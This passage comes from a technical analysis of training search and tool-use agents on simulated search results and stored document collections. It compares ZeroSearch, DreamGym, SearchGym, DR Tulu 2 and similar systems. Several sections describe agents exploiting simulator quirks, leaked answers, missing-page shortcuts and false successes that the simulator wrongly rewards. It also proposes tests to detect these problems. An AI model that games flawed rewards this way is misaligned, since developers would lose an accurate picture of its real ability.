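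The control instructions may have helped agents learn by making the simulator more accurate, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the added difficulty. The instructions also specify how the simulator should respond at each turn and what the final state should be if the agent succeeds. Zuo and colleagues attribute the poor results without instructions to a simulator that lacked the information to respond faithfully.

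The choice of simulator mattered too. Zuo and colleagues trained agents on 4,000 simulated workflows for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Training with the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model as the simulator raised the agent's score on one benchmark from 47.9 to 55.0. Training with a general Qwen model as the simulator gave a score of 47.8.

### Opening more pages

During training, the agent trained in simulation and the one trained on live search both cut their searches from about 5 per attempt to about 3.5. But the agent trained in simulation increased the pages it opened per attempt from 2.5 to 4.0, while the one trained on live search reduced them from 2.5 to 1.5.

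The agent trained on simulated search learned to open pages because the snippets always left something out. The agent trained on real search often found enough information in the snippets, so it learned to skip the pages. Zuo and colleagues present this difference as proof that a simulator can train a chosen skill more effectively than the real web.

Whether it is a skill depends on when the agent does it. Opening a page is worthwhile if

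(chance that the snippet is incomplete) × (value of the missing detail) > cost of opening the page

The simulator's instructions make nearly every snippet incomplete. On the real web, the chance that a snippet is incomplete varies from one result to the next, and some pages are slow, blocked or unhelpful. A skilled agent would open a page when the snippet lacks something it needs, whereas an agent that has merely adapted to the simulator would open pages regardless of what the snippet contains.

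The WideSearch scores support the first interpretation, at least for this kind of task. Filling in a table takes many details that don't fit in a snippet, and the agent that opened more pages scored higher. The agent trained on live search may have adapted too closely to its training, since 1.5 pages per attempt seems low for filling in a whole table. For a question like who came second in a race, opening more pages could waste time.

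A developer could settle this by testing the agent on real search results, with the required detail left in half of the snippets and removed from the rest. If the agent opens far fewer pages when the detail is present, it has learned when to look further. If it opens about as many either way, it has learned a rule that suits the simulator.

The habit isn't simulator exploitation under the earlier definition, because the agent's performance on the real web improved as the habit formed. But that definition doesn't account for the resources used on the extra pages.

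### Whether real tests rule out exploitation

In the tool-use experiments, Zuo and colleagues consider the possibility that an agent improved by exploiting quirks of the simulator or leaked answers. They write that testing on unfamiliar benchmarks in the real environment "eliminates this concern". Such a test does show that the gain isn't wholly an illusion, because a trick that works only in the simulator can't raise a real score. But the change in the real score is a net result:

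change in real score = improvement from useful skills − loss from habits that suit only the simulator

A gain of 12 points could be 12 minus 0 or 20 minus 8. Zeng and colleagues could see the problem in their customer-service experiment only because they tested the agent at several stages with a different simulated customer.

*Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the concern remains. The researchers, at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, trained one version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent to shop in the real WebShop program and another in the WebShop simulator from *From Word to World*. The simulator also predicted whether each purchase met the customer's requirements, and this prediction was used as the reward. The table gives the percentage of 200 test tasks that each agent completed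 in the real WebShop.

| Training updates | Trained in the real WebShop | Trained in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 37.0 | 29.5 |
| 60 | 52.0 | 48.5 |
| 90 | 66.0 | 41.5 |
| 120 | 65.0 | 51.5 |
| 150 | 63.5 | 56.5 |

The agent trained in the simulator nearly doubled its real completion rate, but Mao and colleagues also replayed its simulated purchases in the real WebShop. False successes, which the simulator accepted but the real program did not, rose from 37 of every 1,024 attempts at update 30 to 131 at update 75. False failures stayed between 8 and 12, so the growing errors were almost all in the agent's favour.

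Some increase is natural, because an agent that completes more purchases gives the simulator more chances to accept a bad one. But false successes also grew as a share of all simulated successes, from about 11% to about 22%, as estimated roughly from the test scores. So the agent was learning to shop while also shifting towards purchases that the simulator wrongly accepted, and testing only its real performance would not reveal this shift.

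With GRPO, one false success can distort the advantages of every attempt in a group. If only one of eight attempts truly succeeded, the correct advantages are about +2.65 for that attempt and −0.38 for each of the others. If the simulator wrongly accepts a second attempt, both get +1.73, so training encourages the bad purchase as much as the good one. If all eight attempts really failed and the simulator accepts every one, the errors do no direct harm because the advantages are zero either way.

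These errors held the agent back. Mao and colleagues continued training two copies of the same saved agent on simulated pages, one with the simulator's rewards and the other with rewards from the real program. After 30 more updates, the first scored 51.0 and the second 60.0. In another experiment, correcting only the false successes, and only in half of the groups, raised the final score from 45.0 to 60.5. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large.

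A search agent in a fictional world is less exposed to this error if its reward comes from comparing its answer with the database, because the simulator then can't reward a wrong answer. The simulator can still leak the correct answer, though. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) also checks a simulator by replaying an agent's actions in the real environment, but a developer can't use Google to replay a search for a fictional phone. The developer would have to look for leaks in the simulated results instead.

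Alibaba's Qwen team seems more cautious elsewhere. In its blog, the team calls interaction with real environments the gold standard for making agents reliable, according to 智东西's *开源！阿里甩出首个语言世界模型，能造智能体环境* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release.

### Grounding the simulator in stored experience

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, a system from Meta and several universities. To keep its simulator accurate, DreamGym gives it examples of what happened in similar situations. The main version uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

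Before each response, DreamGym searches a store of past experience. It represents the current situation and the agent's action as a list of numbers, compares this list with the one for every stored pair, and retrieves the closest matches. The simulator receives these examples along with the task and the history so far. It reasons in writing, then predicts the next situation and the reward, which is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

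The store starts with recordings from the real environment, and DreamGym adds new simulated experience as training continues. This keeps the examples relevant to what the agent is currently doing, but the simulator can also retrieve its own earlier mistakes as evidence. Chen and colleagues don't report what share of the retrieved examples were real.

DreamGym also generates new tasks based on those that the agent completes about half the time. It picks these by the variance of their rewards, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for a task with success rate *p* and is highest at *p* = 0.5. Tasks that the agent always or never completes have zero variance, so they provide no training signal for GRPO.

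The table shows how a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent performed in the real environments after training with GRPO. WebArena tests agents on working copies of websites such as shops and forums.

| Training | Real steps used by the agent | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 66.1 | 79.8 | 6.1 |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 68.3 | 71.0 | 12.7 |
| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 72.1 | 82.4 | 11.2 |

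Across three agents and two training algorithms, training only in DreamGym scored higher than real training in 2 of 12 comparisons on WebShop and ALFWorld. It averaged 3.7 points lower, although Chen and colleagues say that it matches real training. This is still a good result for an agent that had no real practice, but the table's zero for real practice leaves out the recordings used to build the simulator, which for WebShop came to 3,600 sessions.

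The paper's text reports WebArena success rates above 30%, but the published scores for agents trained only in DreamGym range from 9.1% to 14.5%. These agents beat agents trained on the real websites, but that training was badly hampered. Chen and colleagues could run only four copies of the websites at once, some attempts failed to run properly, and the scoring program misjudged some tasks.

Removing the store of experience lowered the WebShop score from 63.9 to 59.2, so the retrieved examples seem to help. Removing the written reasoning lowered it more, to 55.8.

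Chen and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much an agent improves in the real environment:

real gain ≥ simulated gain − update penalty − 2 × [ ε<sub>R</sub> / (1 − γ) + 2γ*R*<sub>max</sub>ε<sub>P</sub> / (1 − γ)² ]

Here ε<sub>R</sub> is the simulator's largest error in any reward, ε<sub>P</sub> is its largest error in the probabilities of what happens next, *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible reward per step, and γ is the factor that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. The update penalty grows with the size of the policy change.

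The limit guarantees very little in practice. With perfect rewards, γ = 0.9, *R*<sub>max</sub> = 1 and an ε<sub>P</sub> of only 0.01, the last term is 3.6, even though an agent in DreamGym can't earn more than 1 on a task. The limit also uses the worst-case value of each error over every possible situation.

Training briefly in the real environment after the simulator is a more practical safeguard, because habits that work only in the simulator stop earning rewards. Agents given 5,000 real steps after DreamGym beat those trained on 80,000 real steps in 9 of 12 comparisons on WebShop and ALFWorld. Across all 12, they scored an average of 3.7 points higher.

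The order of real and simulated training may affect the results. When Mao and colleagues trained an agent in their simulator for the first half and in the real WebShop for the second, it scored 62.5, about the same as the 63.5 from training entirely in the real WebShop. Their best result, 68.5, came from starting with 30 updates in the real WebShop and then choosing at random between it and the simulator for each group of attempts. That run used 40% less real interaction than training entirely in the real WebShop. This reduction isn't luck, but the 5-point lead easily could be, since there were only 200 test tasks.

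## Stored document collections in place of generated results

Developers can also have a language model write the training questions, and sometimes the documents too, before training begins. The agent then practises by searching the stored documents locally.

A fixed collection removes two of ZeroSearch's weaknesses. The documents don't change between searches, so the agent can't get a new birthplace for the same singer on its second search. The retrieval program also receives only the query, not the question or the stored answer, so the stored answer can't influence the results. For the KLM question, the query "plane nickname" would return whatever best matches those two words. Repeating a query returns the same results, so an agent that gets poor results has to reword its query.

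A vague query can still find the right document if the collection is small. If one document in 1,000 matches the query about equally well, a collection of 3,600 documents contains about four matches, which all fit on a page of five results. A collection of 32 million contains 32,000 matches, so the right one has about a 1 in 6,400 chance of appearing on the page.

Stored collections have problems too, because pages can be missing, the content goes out of date, and the questions may follow patterns that an agent learns to expect.

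### A fictional world written in advance

Like the search experiments in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, SearchGym, from Zhang and colleagues, uses a fictional world, but a language model writes all of its pages before training. The world starts as a *knowledge graph*, a network of entities, such as people, cities and organisations, linked by their relationships. A program fills in the graph according to fixed rules. For example, each city belongs to one country, and each person has exactly one spouse.

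A language model then writes a Wikipedia-style page for each entity, based on its attributes and links to neighbours. The prompt includes a randomly chosen web page template, so the pages vary in layout. This produces about 3,600 pages, each with its own address. The agent can search for snippets or open a page in full.

The pages should agree on the facts in the graph because they are all based on it. The model may add details that conflict between pages, but the agent will find the same conflicts every time.

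Zhang and colleagues also test whether an agent could find each fact. For every link, they run 15 queries against the collection and keep the link only if at least 5 of them retrieve the target page. If each query succeeds independently with probability *q*, the link survives with probability

P(keep) = Σ<sub>*k*=5</sub><sup>15</sup> C(15, *k*) *q*<sup>*k*</sup> (1 − *q*)<sup>15−*k*</sup>

This comes to 16% when *q* is 0.2, 60% when *q* is one third and 94% when *q* is 0.5. The test therefore removes most links that are hard to find. It prevents the problem Zhao and colleagues found in Search-R1's copy of Wikipedia, which lacked the evidence for many training questions. But it also removes facts that only an unusual query would find, and real investigations sometimes depend on those.

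To write a question, a program picks a path through the surviving links, without visiting any entity twice, and a language model turns the path into ordinary language. There are about 41,000 questions of three types:

- **Simple** (31,648 questions): a single chain of facts.
- **Parallel** (6,802): two separate chains whose results the agent must combine, for instance by comparing two people.
- **Combo** (2,622): the answer to one chain becomes part of the query for the next. All of these have more than six hops.

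Training starts with simple questions of up to six hops, then adds the other types, with up to 12 hops. The agent has at most 16 turns per question in training, so it can make only a few failed queries on a 12-hop question unless one page supplies several of the facts. The reward is word-overlap F1, as in ZeroSearch.

The rules that keep this world consistent also make it simpler than the real one. An agent trained there never has to work out which of someone's two marriages a question is about, and every fact it needs has already passed a retrieval test.

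### SearchGym's scores against ZeroSearch and Search-R1

The table gives average scores on the seven usual question sets. The last column shows how many of the full 125 Bamboogle questions are consistent with each ZeroSearch score.

| Model | SearchGym | Search-R1 | ZeroSearch | Bamboogle questions implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B base | 47.23 | 32.89 | 32.66 | 125 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B instruct | 49.51 | 35.66 | 31.72 | 72 |
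| LLaMA-3.2-3B instruct | 54.96 | 30.48 | 30.98 | 72 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B base | 58.56 | 52.63 (PPO), 39.70 (GRPO) | 39.87 | 125 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B instruct | 46.51 | 39.67 (PPO), 42.87 (GRPO) | 38.07 | 72 |

SearchGym has the highest average in every row, but the rows don't all use the same scoring. A judge model, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, graded SearchGym's answers, while the LLaMA scores for ZeroSearch are Sun and colleagues' exact-match figures. The seven ZeroSearch scores for Qwen-2.5-3B instruct average 31.70, which is also Sun and colleagues' exact-match average for that model, though the table prints 31.72. The ZeroSearch row for Qwen-2.5-7B instruct may be partly copied too, since its Bamboogle score fits the 72-question version.

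Search-R1's scores give a rough idea of how much the grading matters. Jin and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, trained with PPO, averaged 43.1 by exact match in their own tests, and the corresponding agent here scored 52.63. If the judge adds about 10 points, it accounts for that much of SearchGym's 24-point lead over ZeroSearch with LLaMA. The claim that SearchGym improves on both rivals by about 80% with this model therefore exaggerates its advantage.

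The two base models provide a better comparison, because their ZeroSearch scores fit the full Bamboogle set and appear to come from new tests. SearchGym leads ZeroSearch by 14.6 points with the smaller model and 18.7 with the larger. With the larger model, the lead is 26.4 points on multi-hop sets and 8.4 on single-hop ones, as one would expect if training on short questions limited ZeroSearch's agents.

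Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stored documents. SearchGym's agents trained on longer questions and could open pages. In these tests, all the agents searched the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, whereas Sun and colleagues had tested their ZeroSearch agents with Google. The released ZeroSearch agent also did badly in Wan and colleagues' independent test. Zhang and colleagues report the best saved version of each agent they trained, which would favour SearchGym if they chose it by its test scores. The results also depend heavily on the training algorithm. With the 7-billion-parameter base model, SearchGym leads Search-R1 by 5.9 points if Search-R1 trained with PPO and by 18.9 if it trained with GRPO.

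Training on fictional many-hop chains seems less useful for simple questions. With the newer Qwen3-4B, retrieving documents once and then answering scored 55.9 on Natural Questions, while the SearchGym agent scored 50.5. Retrieving once also scored higher on PopQA.

The comparison on the live web is with ASearcher, a search agent that also has a version trained on live search. A question counts as solved if any of four attempts is correct.

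| 7-billion-parameter agent | GAIA, 103 questions | xbench-DeepSearch | Searches per question | Pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher, local training | 27 solved | 43% | 7.03 | 0.03 |
| ASearcher, live training | 40 solved | 32% | 5.92 | 0.07 |
| SearchGym | 44 solved | 49% | 3.71 | 0.90 |

The SearchGym agent never trained on real facts, so its results are good evidence that search skills learned from fictional data carry over to the web. Its lead of four GAIA questions over the live-trained ASearcher could easily be chance. Its 17-point lead on xbench is less likely to be chance, although the two ASearcher agents rank in opposite order on the two tests, which suggests that the scores are noisy.

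Zhang and colleagues also held back 642 questions about the fictional world for testing. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on the simple questions from 17.6 to 75.0, while DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model, scored 69.4. On the harder questions, DeepSeek scored 47.6 and the trained Qwen3-8B scored 40.6. Qwen3-8B may have done better on the simple questions partly because it was familiar with this world's page layouts and kinds of relationship, which wouldn't help it elsewhere.

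### Building the questions and the collection together

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit laboratory, released DR Tulu 2, an agent with 4 billion parameters, on 1 December 2026. The paper *DR Tulu 2*, by Chen, Faria and colleagues, describes how they trained the agent on stored copies of real pages. They built the training environments with their system DR-Anything.

The process starts with a document collection and as few as 100 *seeds*, which can be names, facts or documents that users have clicked on. A research agent explores the collection from each seed, then writes a question based on what it found, along with criteria for grading the answer. The agent in training receives only the question.

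DR-Anything then adds pages the trained agent will probably look for. It simulates the queries an agent might send for each question, runs them once on the real web and stores the pages they find. Goodtech's *DR Tulu 2*, a French news report, describes the finished index as using BM25 keyword search over a collection that includes distracting pages.

The added pages matter because searching includes following leads that turn out to be wrong. Suppose a question describes a novelist, and three writers fit the first clue. If the collection contains only the pages used to write the question, searches for two of the writers find nothing, and the agent can answer with the third without checking any other clue. It would learn to choose whichever writer has a page, which is useless on the web. With pages for all three, the agent has to read and compare them.

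Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the document collection by changing it while keeping the questions the same. Training on the expanded collection gave better results than training on a fixed one such as Wikipedia.

One study built environments for general web search, company filings and scientific literature, and compared local training with live training across the three. The untrained agent scored 27.5% on the live web.

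| | Trained on live search | Trained on stored pages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the live web | 35.4% | 38.2% |
| Search fees | $4,548 | $17.52 |
| Average wait for search results per attempt | 186 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

Chen and colleagues conclude that there is no sim-to-real gap. The term here refers to the difference in accuracy on the live web between an agent trained locally and one trained with live search. This is the more practical comparison because it tests whether local training reduces accuracy. The locally trained agent scored 2.8 points higher, though a lead that small may not appear in another run. The result conflicts with Wan and colleagues' conclusion that training with live search is substantially better.

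Surprisingly, training with a weaker retrieval program led to more persistent searching and higher accuracy on the live web than training with a stronger one that compares meanings. In Jin and colleagues' experiments with short questions, the agent trained with BM25 also searched more, but it did worse on Google than the agents trained with E5. Persistence probably helps more when a question takes dozens of searches, and DR Tulu 2 could make up to 150 tool calls per attempt.

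The finished model averaged 49.3% on ten sets of research questions. This was 9.7 points above the best earlier open research agent and 0.9 points below a general model with nearly 100 times as many parameters. Its scores also improved on subjects outside its training as Chen and colleagues added the science and finance environments.

### What the fees leave out

The $17.52 pays for the web searches that DR-Anything makes while it builds the environments. It doesn't cover the computing time of the research agent that writes the questions, the machines that store and search the pages, or the graphics processors that train the policy. Live training also needs those graphics processors, but not a local index. The 260-fold saving therefore applies only to search fees, and the saving on the whole project must be much smaller.

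Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* reports that a single attempt often involves more than 100 searches and that a full run can send about 10 million queries. Search fees for the original DR Tulu were about $5,000. If that run also sent 10 million queries, the price was about 50 cents per thousand, well below the $9 in Sun and colleagues' estimate for ZeroSearch. At this price, $17.52 would buy about 35,000 queries, and developers can reuse the retrieved pages in every later run.

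Speed may matter as much as money. Ai2 assumes a limit of 300 live requests per second in its projections. At that rate, 10 million queries take just over nine hours, no matter how many processors the developer has. Waiting slows each attempt even below the limit: an attempt that makes 100 searches and waits 186 seconds in total loses almost two seconds per search.

Safety is another reason to keep training off the web. *OpenAI Built a Giant Fake Internet for Its Agents* (Pearl, 2026) reports that OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without internet access.

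### Complete evidence and realistic distraction

*REDSearcher* (2026) sets two requirements for a local search environment. The collection must contain all the evidence needed to answer each question, because otherwise an agent gets no reward for searching well. That evidence must also be scattered among many distracting documents, so that an agent that searches badly is not rewarded.

*REDSearcher* also measures how hard a question is, which the number of hops captures only partly. One measure is how many unknowns the agent must consider at once. For this, the paper represents each question as a graph and uses the graph's *treewidth*. Finding the treewidth involves dividing the graph's nodes into overlapping groups and arranging the groups in a tree, so that every link falls inside some group and the groups containing any given node are connected in the tree. The treewidth is the smallest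 possible size of the largest group, minus one.

A chain of facts has a treewidth of 1, because each step involves only two neighbouring nodes. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to find the 1990 gangster film in which the director cast his daughter as the main character's daughter. The film, the director and the actress are all linked to one another, so the treewidth is 2. The agent can't confirm any of the three without checking the other two.

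The cost of reasoning grows roughly as

cost ≈ *N* × *d*<sup>*k*+1</sup>

where *N* is the number of hops, *d* the number of candidates at each step and *k* the treewidth. With six hops and five candidates, the cost is 150 for a chain, 750 for a treewidth of 2 and 3,750 for a treewidth of 3.

A question with a complicated graph can still be easy to answer. For example, a single page about *The Godfather Part III* could supply the film, the director and his daughter. *REDSearcher* therefore also measures *minimum source dispersion*, the smallest number of documents that together contain all the necessary facts.

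By the same measure, SearchGym's longest questions seem less demanding than their hop counts imply. Each page describes an entity's links to its neighbours. If these descriptions cover links in both directions, an agent could get all 12 facts in a 12-hop chain by reading every second page, six in total, though it would still have to find those pages.

To make harder questions, *REDSearcher* starts from Wikipedia topics, collects related facts from Wikidata and linked web pages, and has a language model add connections that form loops. It also replaces names with descriptions that the agent must use a tool to resolve, such as a city about two hours' drive west of another place. It then discards any question that a language model can answer without tools, which makes it harder for an agent to earn the reward from memory.

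### When the collection lacks the answer

The agent in *ProMMSearchAgent* answers questions about images. Its training questions come from news sites such as CNN and the BBC, but its text searches during training cover only a 2025 copy of Wikipedia. The paper acknowledges that many complex queries cannot be answered from such a collection.

Its remedy is to reward the decision to search as well as the answer. Before training, the developers had the model attempt each question eight times without tools. If all eight attempts failed, they marked the question as needing a search, which was the case for about 65% of the 6,549 questions. The reward for an attempt is

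reward = 0.7 × (answer is right) + 0.2 × (decision to search matches the mark) + 0.1 × (format is valid)

When the collection can't answer a question, an agent that searches and fails earns 0.3, while one that guesses wrongly from memory earns 0.1, so training still favours searching. But the middle term depends only on whether the agent used a tool, so a nonsense query earns the same 0.2 as a careful one. The reward therefore trains the agent to decide when to search but doesn't train it to write better queries.

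When the trained agent switched to live Google text search, it scored 63.1 on one set of image questions, compared with 58.0 for MMSearch-R1, an agent trained on live search. The version of ProMMSearchAgent trained on live results is a more direct comparison. It was only 1.88 points more accurate and took 13.1 times as long to train. Image search used stored results in both training and testing, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of live image search.

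DR Tulu 2 showed no such loss, possibly because it fetched pages to suit its questions, while ProMMSearchAgent paired news questions with an encyclopedia. The two projects differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

A very large collection is another way to reduce the number of missing pages. Qu and colleagues used LiteResearcher's 32 million pages to train a 4-billion-parameter agent that scored 71.3% on GAIA and 78.0% on xbench-DeepSearch, ahead of some much larger models, including Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch. Its advantage over Tongyi DeepResearch evidently doesn't extend to every kind of research, since Tongyi DeepResearch was the strongest earlier open agent in Ai2's comparison, which included LiteResearcher and covered finance and science as well as general search.

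Developers can also store only part of the environment. *VideoResearchAgent* (2026) cites ZeroSearch as its inspiration but doesn't generate results. It replaces live video platforms with a collection of 43,751 videos and 1.39 million still frames, and copies the format and addresses of the live service. General web search stays live, presumably because the video tools were the slow and unreliable part. A live web page can therefore mention a video that the collection doesn't contain.

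Stored collections can also be used to produce training examples. NVIDIA's developer guide *deep research trajectories* cites OpenResearcher, whose recorded searches over a fixed collection were enough to train one of NVIDIA's models without web search fees.

Age affects stored collections differently from live search. ZeroSearch's training examples paired old questions with new Google results, so correct results could be mistaken for noise. When developers build the questions and the collection together, the answers still match the documents as both get older, so the reward stays correct. The agent may still learn outdated facts, and it gets little practice at noticing that a page is older than the question requires.

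### Generated and retrieved environments compared

| | Results generated for each query (ZeroSearch) | Fictional pages, stored (SearchGym) | Real pages, stored (DR Tulu 2, LiteResearcher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | Computing time for every search | Writing the pages once, then cheap searches | Collecting the pages once, then cheap searches |
| **Control** | The developer can change the quality of results at any step | The developer sets the facts and the number of hops in advance | The developer chooses the pages and the retrieval program, but not what the pages say |
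| **Consistency** | Results can contradict earlier ones | Pages share one set of facts | Pages disagree as they do on the web, and stay the same |
| **Coverage** | Any topic, but the model may invent the facts | One small fictional world | Real topics, but only the pages somebody stored |
| **Easiest to exploit** | The answer in the simulator's prompt | The small collection and the regular questions | Gaps that point to the right answer |

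ZeroSearch's clearest advantage is control over the quality of search results, but developers can get much of the same control with a stored collection. They could mix irrelevant documents into the results and raise their share over time, or switch to a weaker retrieval program partway through training. However, a stored collection can't provide useful results for a query about something nobody anticipated.

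The proof that almost any imperfect simulator is exploitable also applies to stored collections, because searching one is not the same as searching the web. But a fixed collection is easier to check than ZeroSearch's simulator, whose results don't exist until the agent sends a query. To look for the missing-page shortcut, for example, a developer could list the wrong candidates that agents consider for each question and count how many have pages in the collection. If nearly every correct answer has a page and only a third of the wrong candidates do, an agent can earn rewards by checking which candidate turns up in the results. The developer can then fetch the missing pages before training starts.
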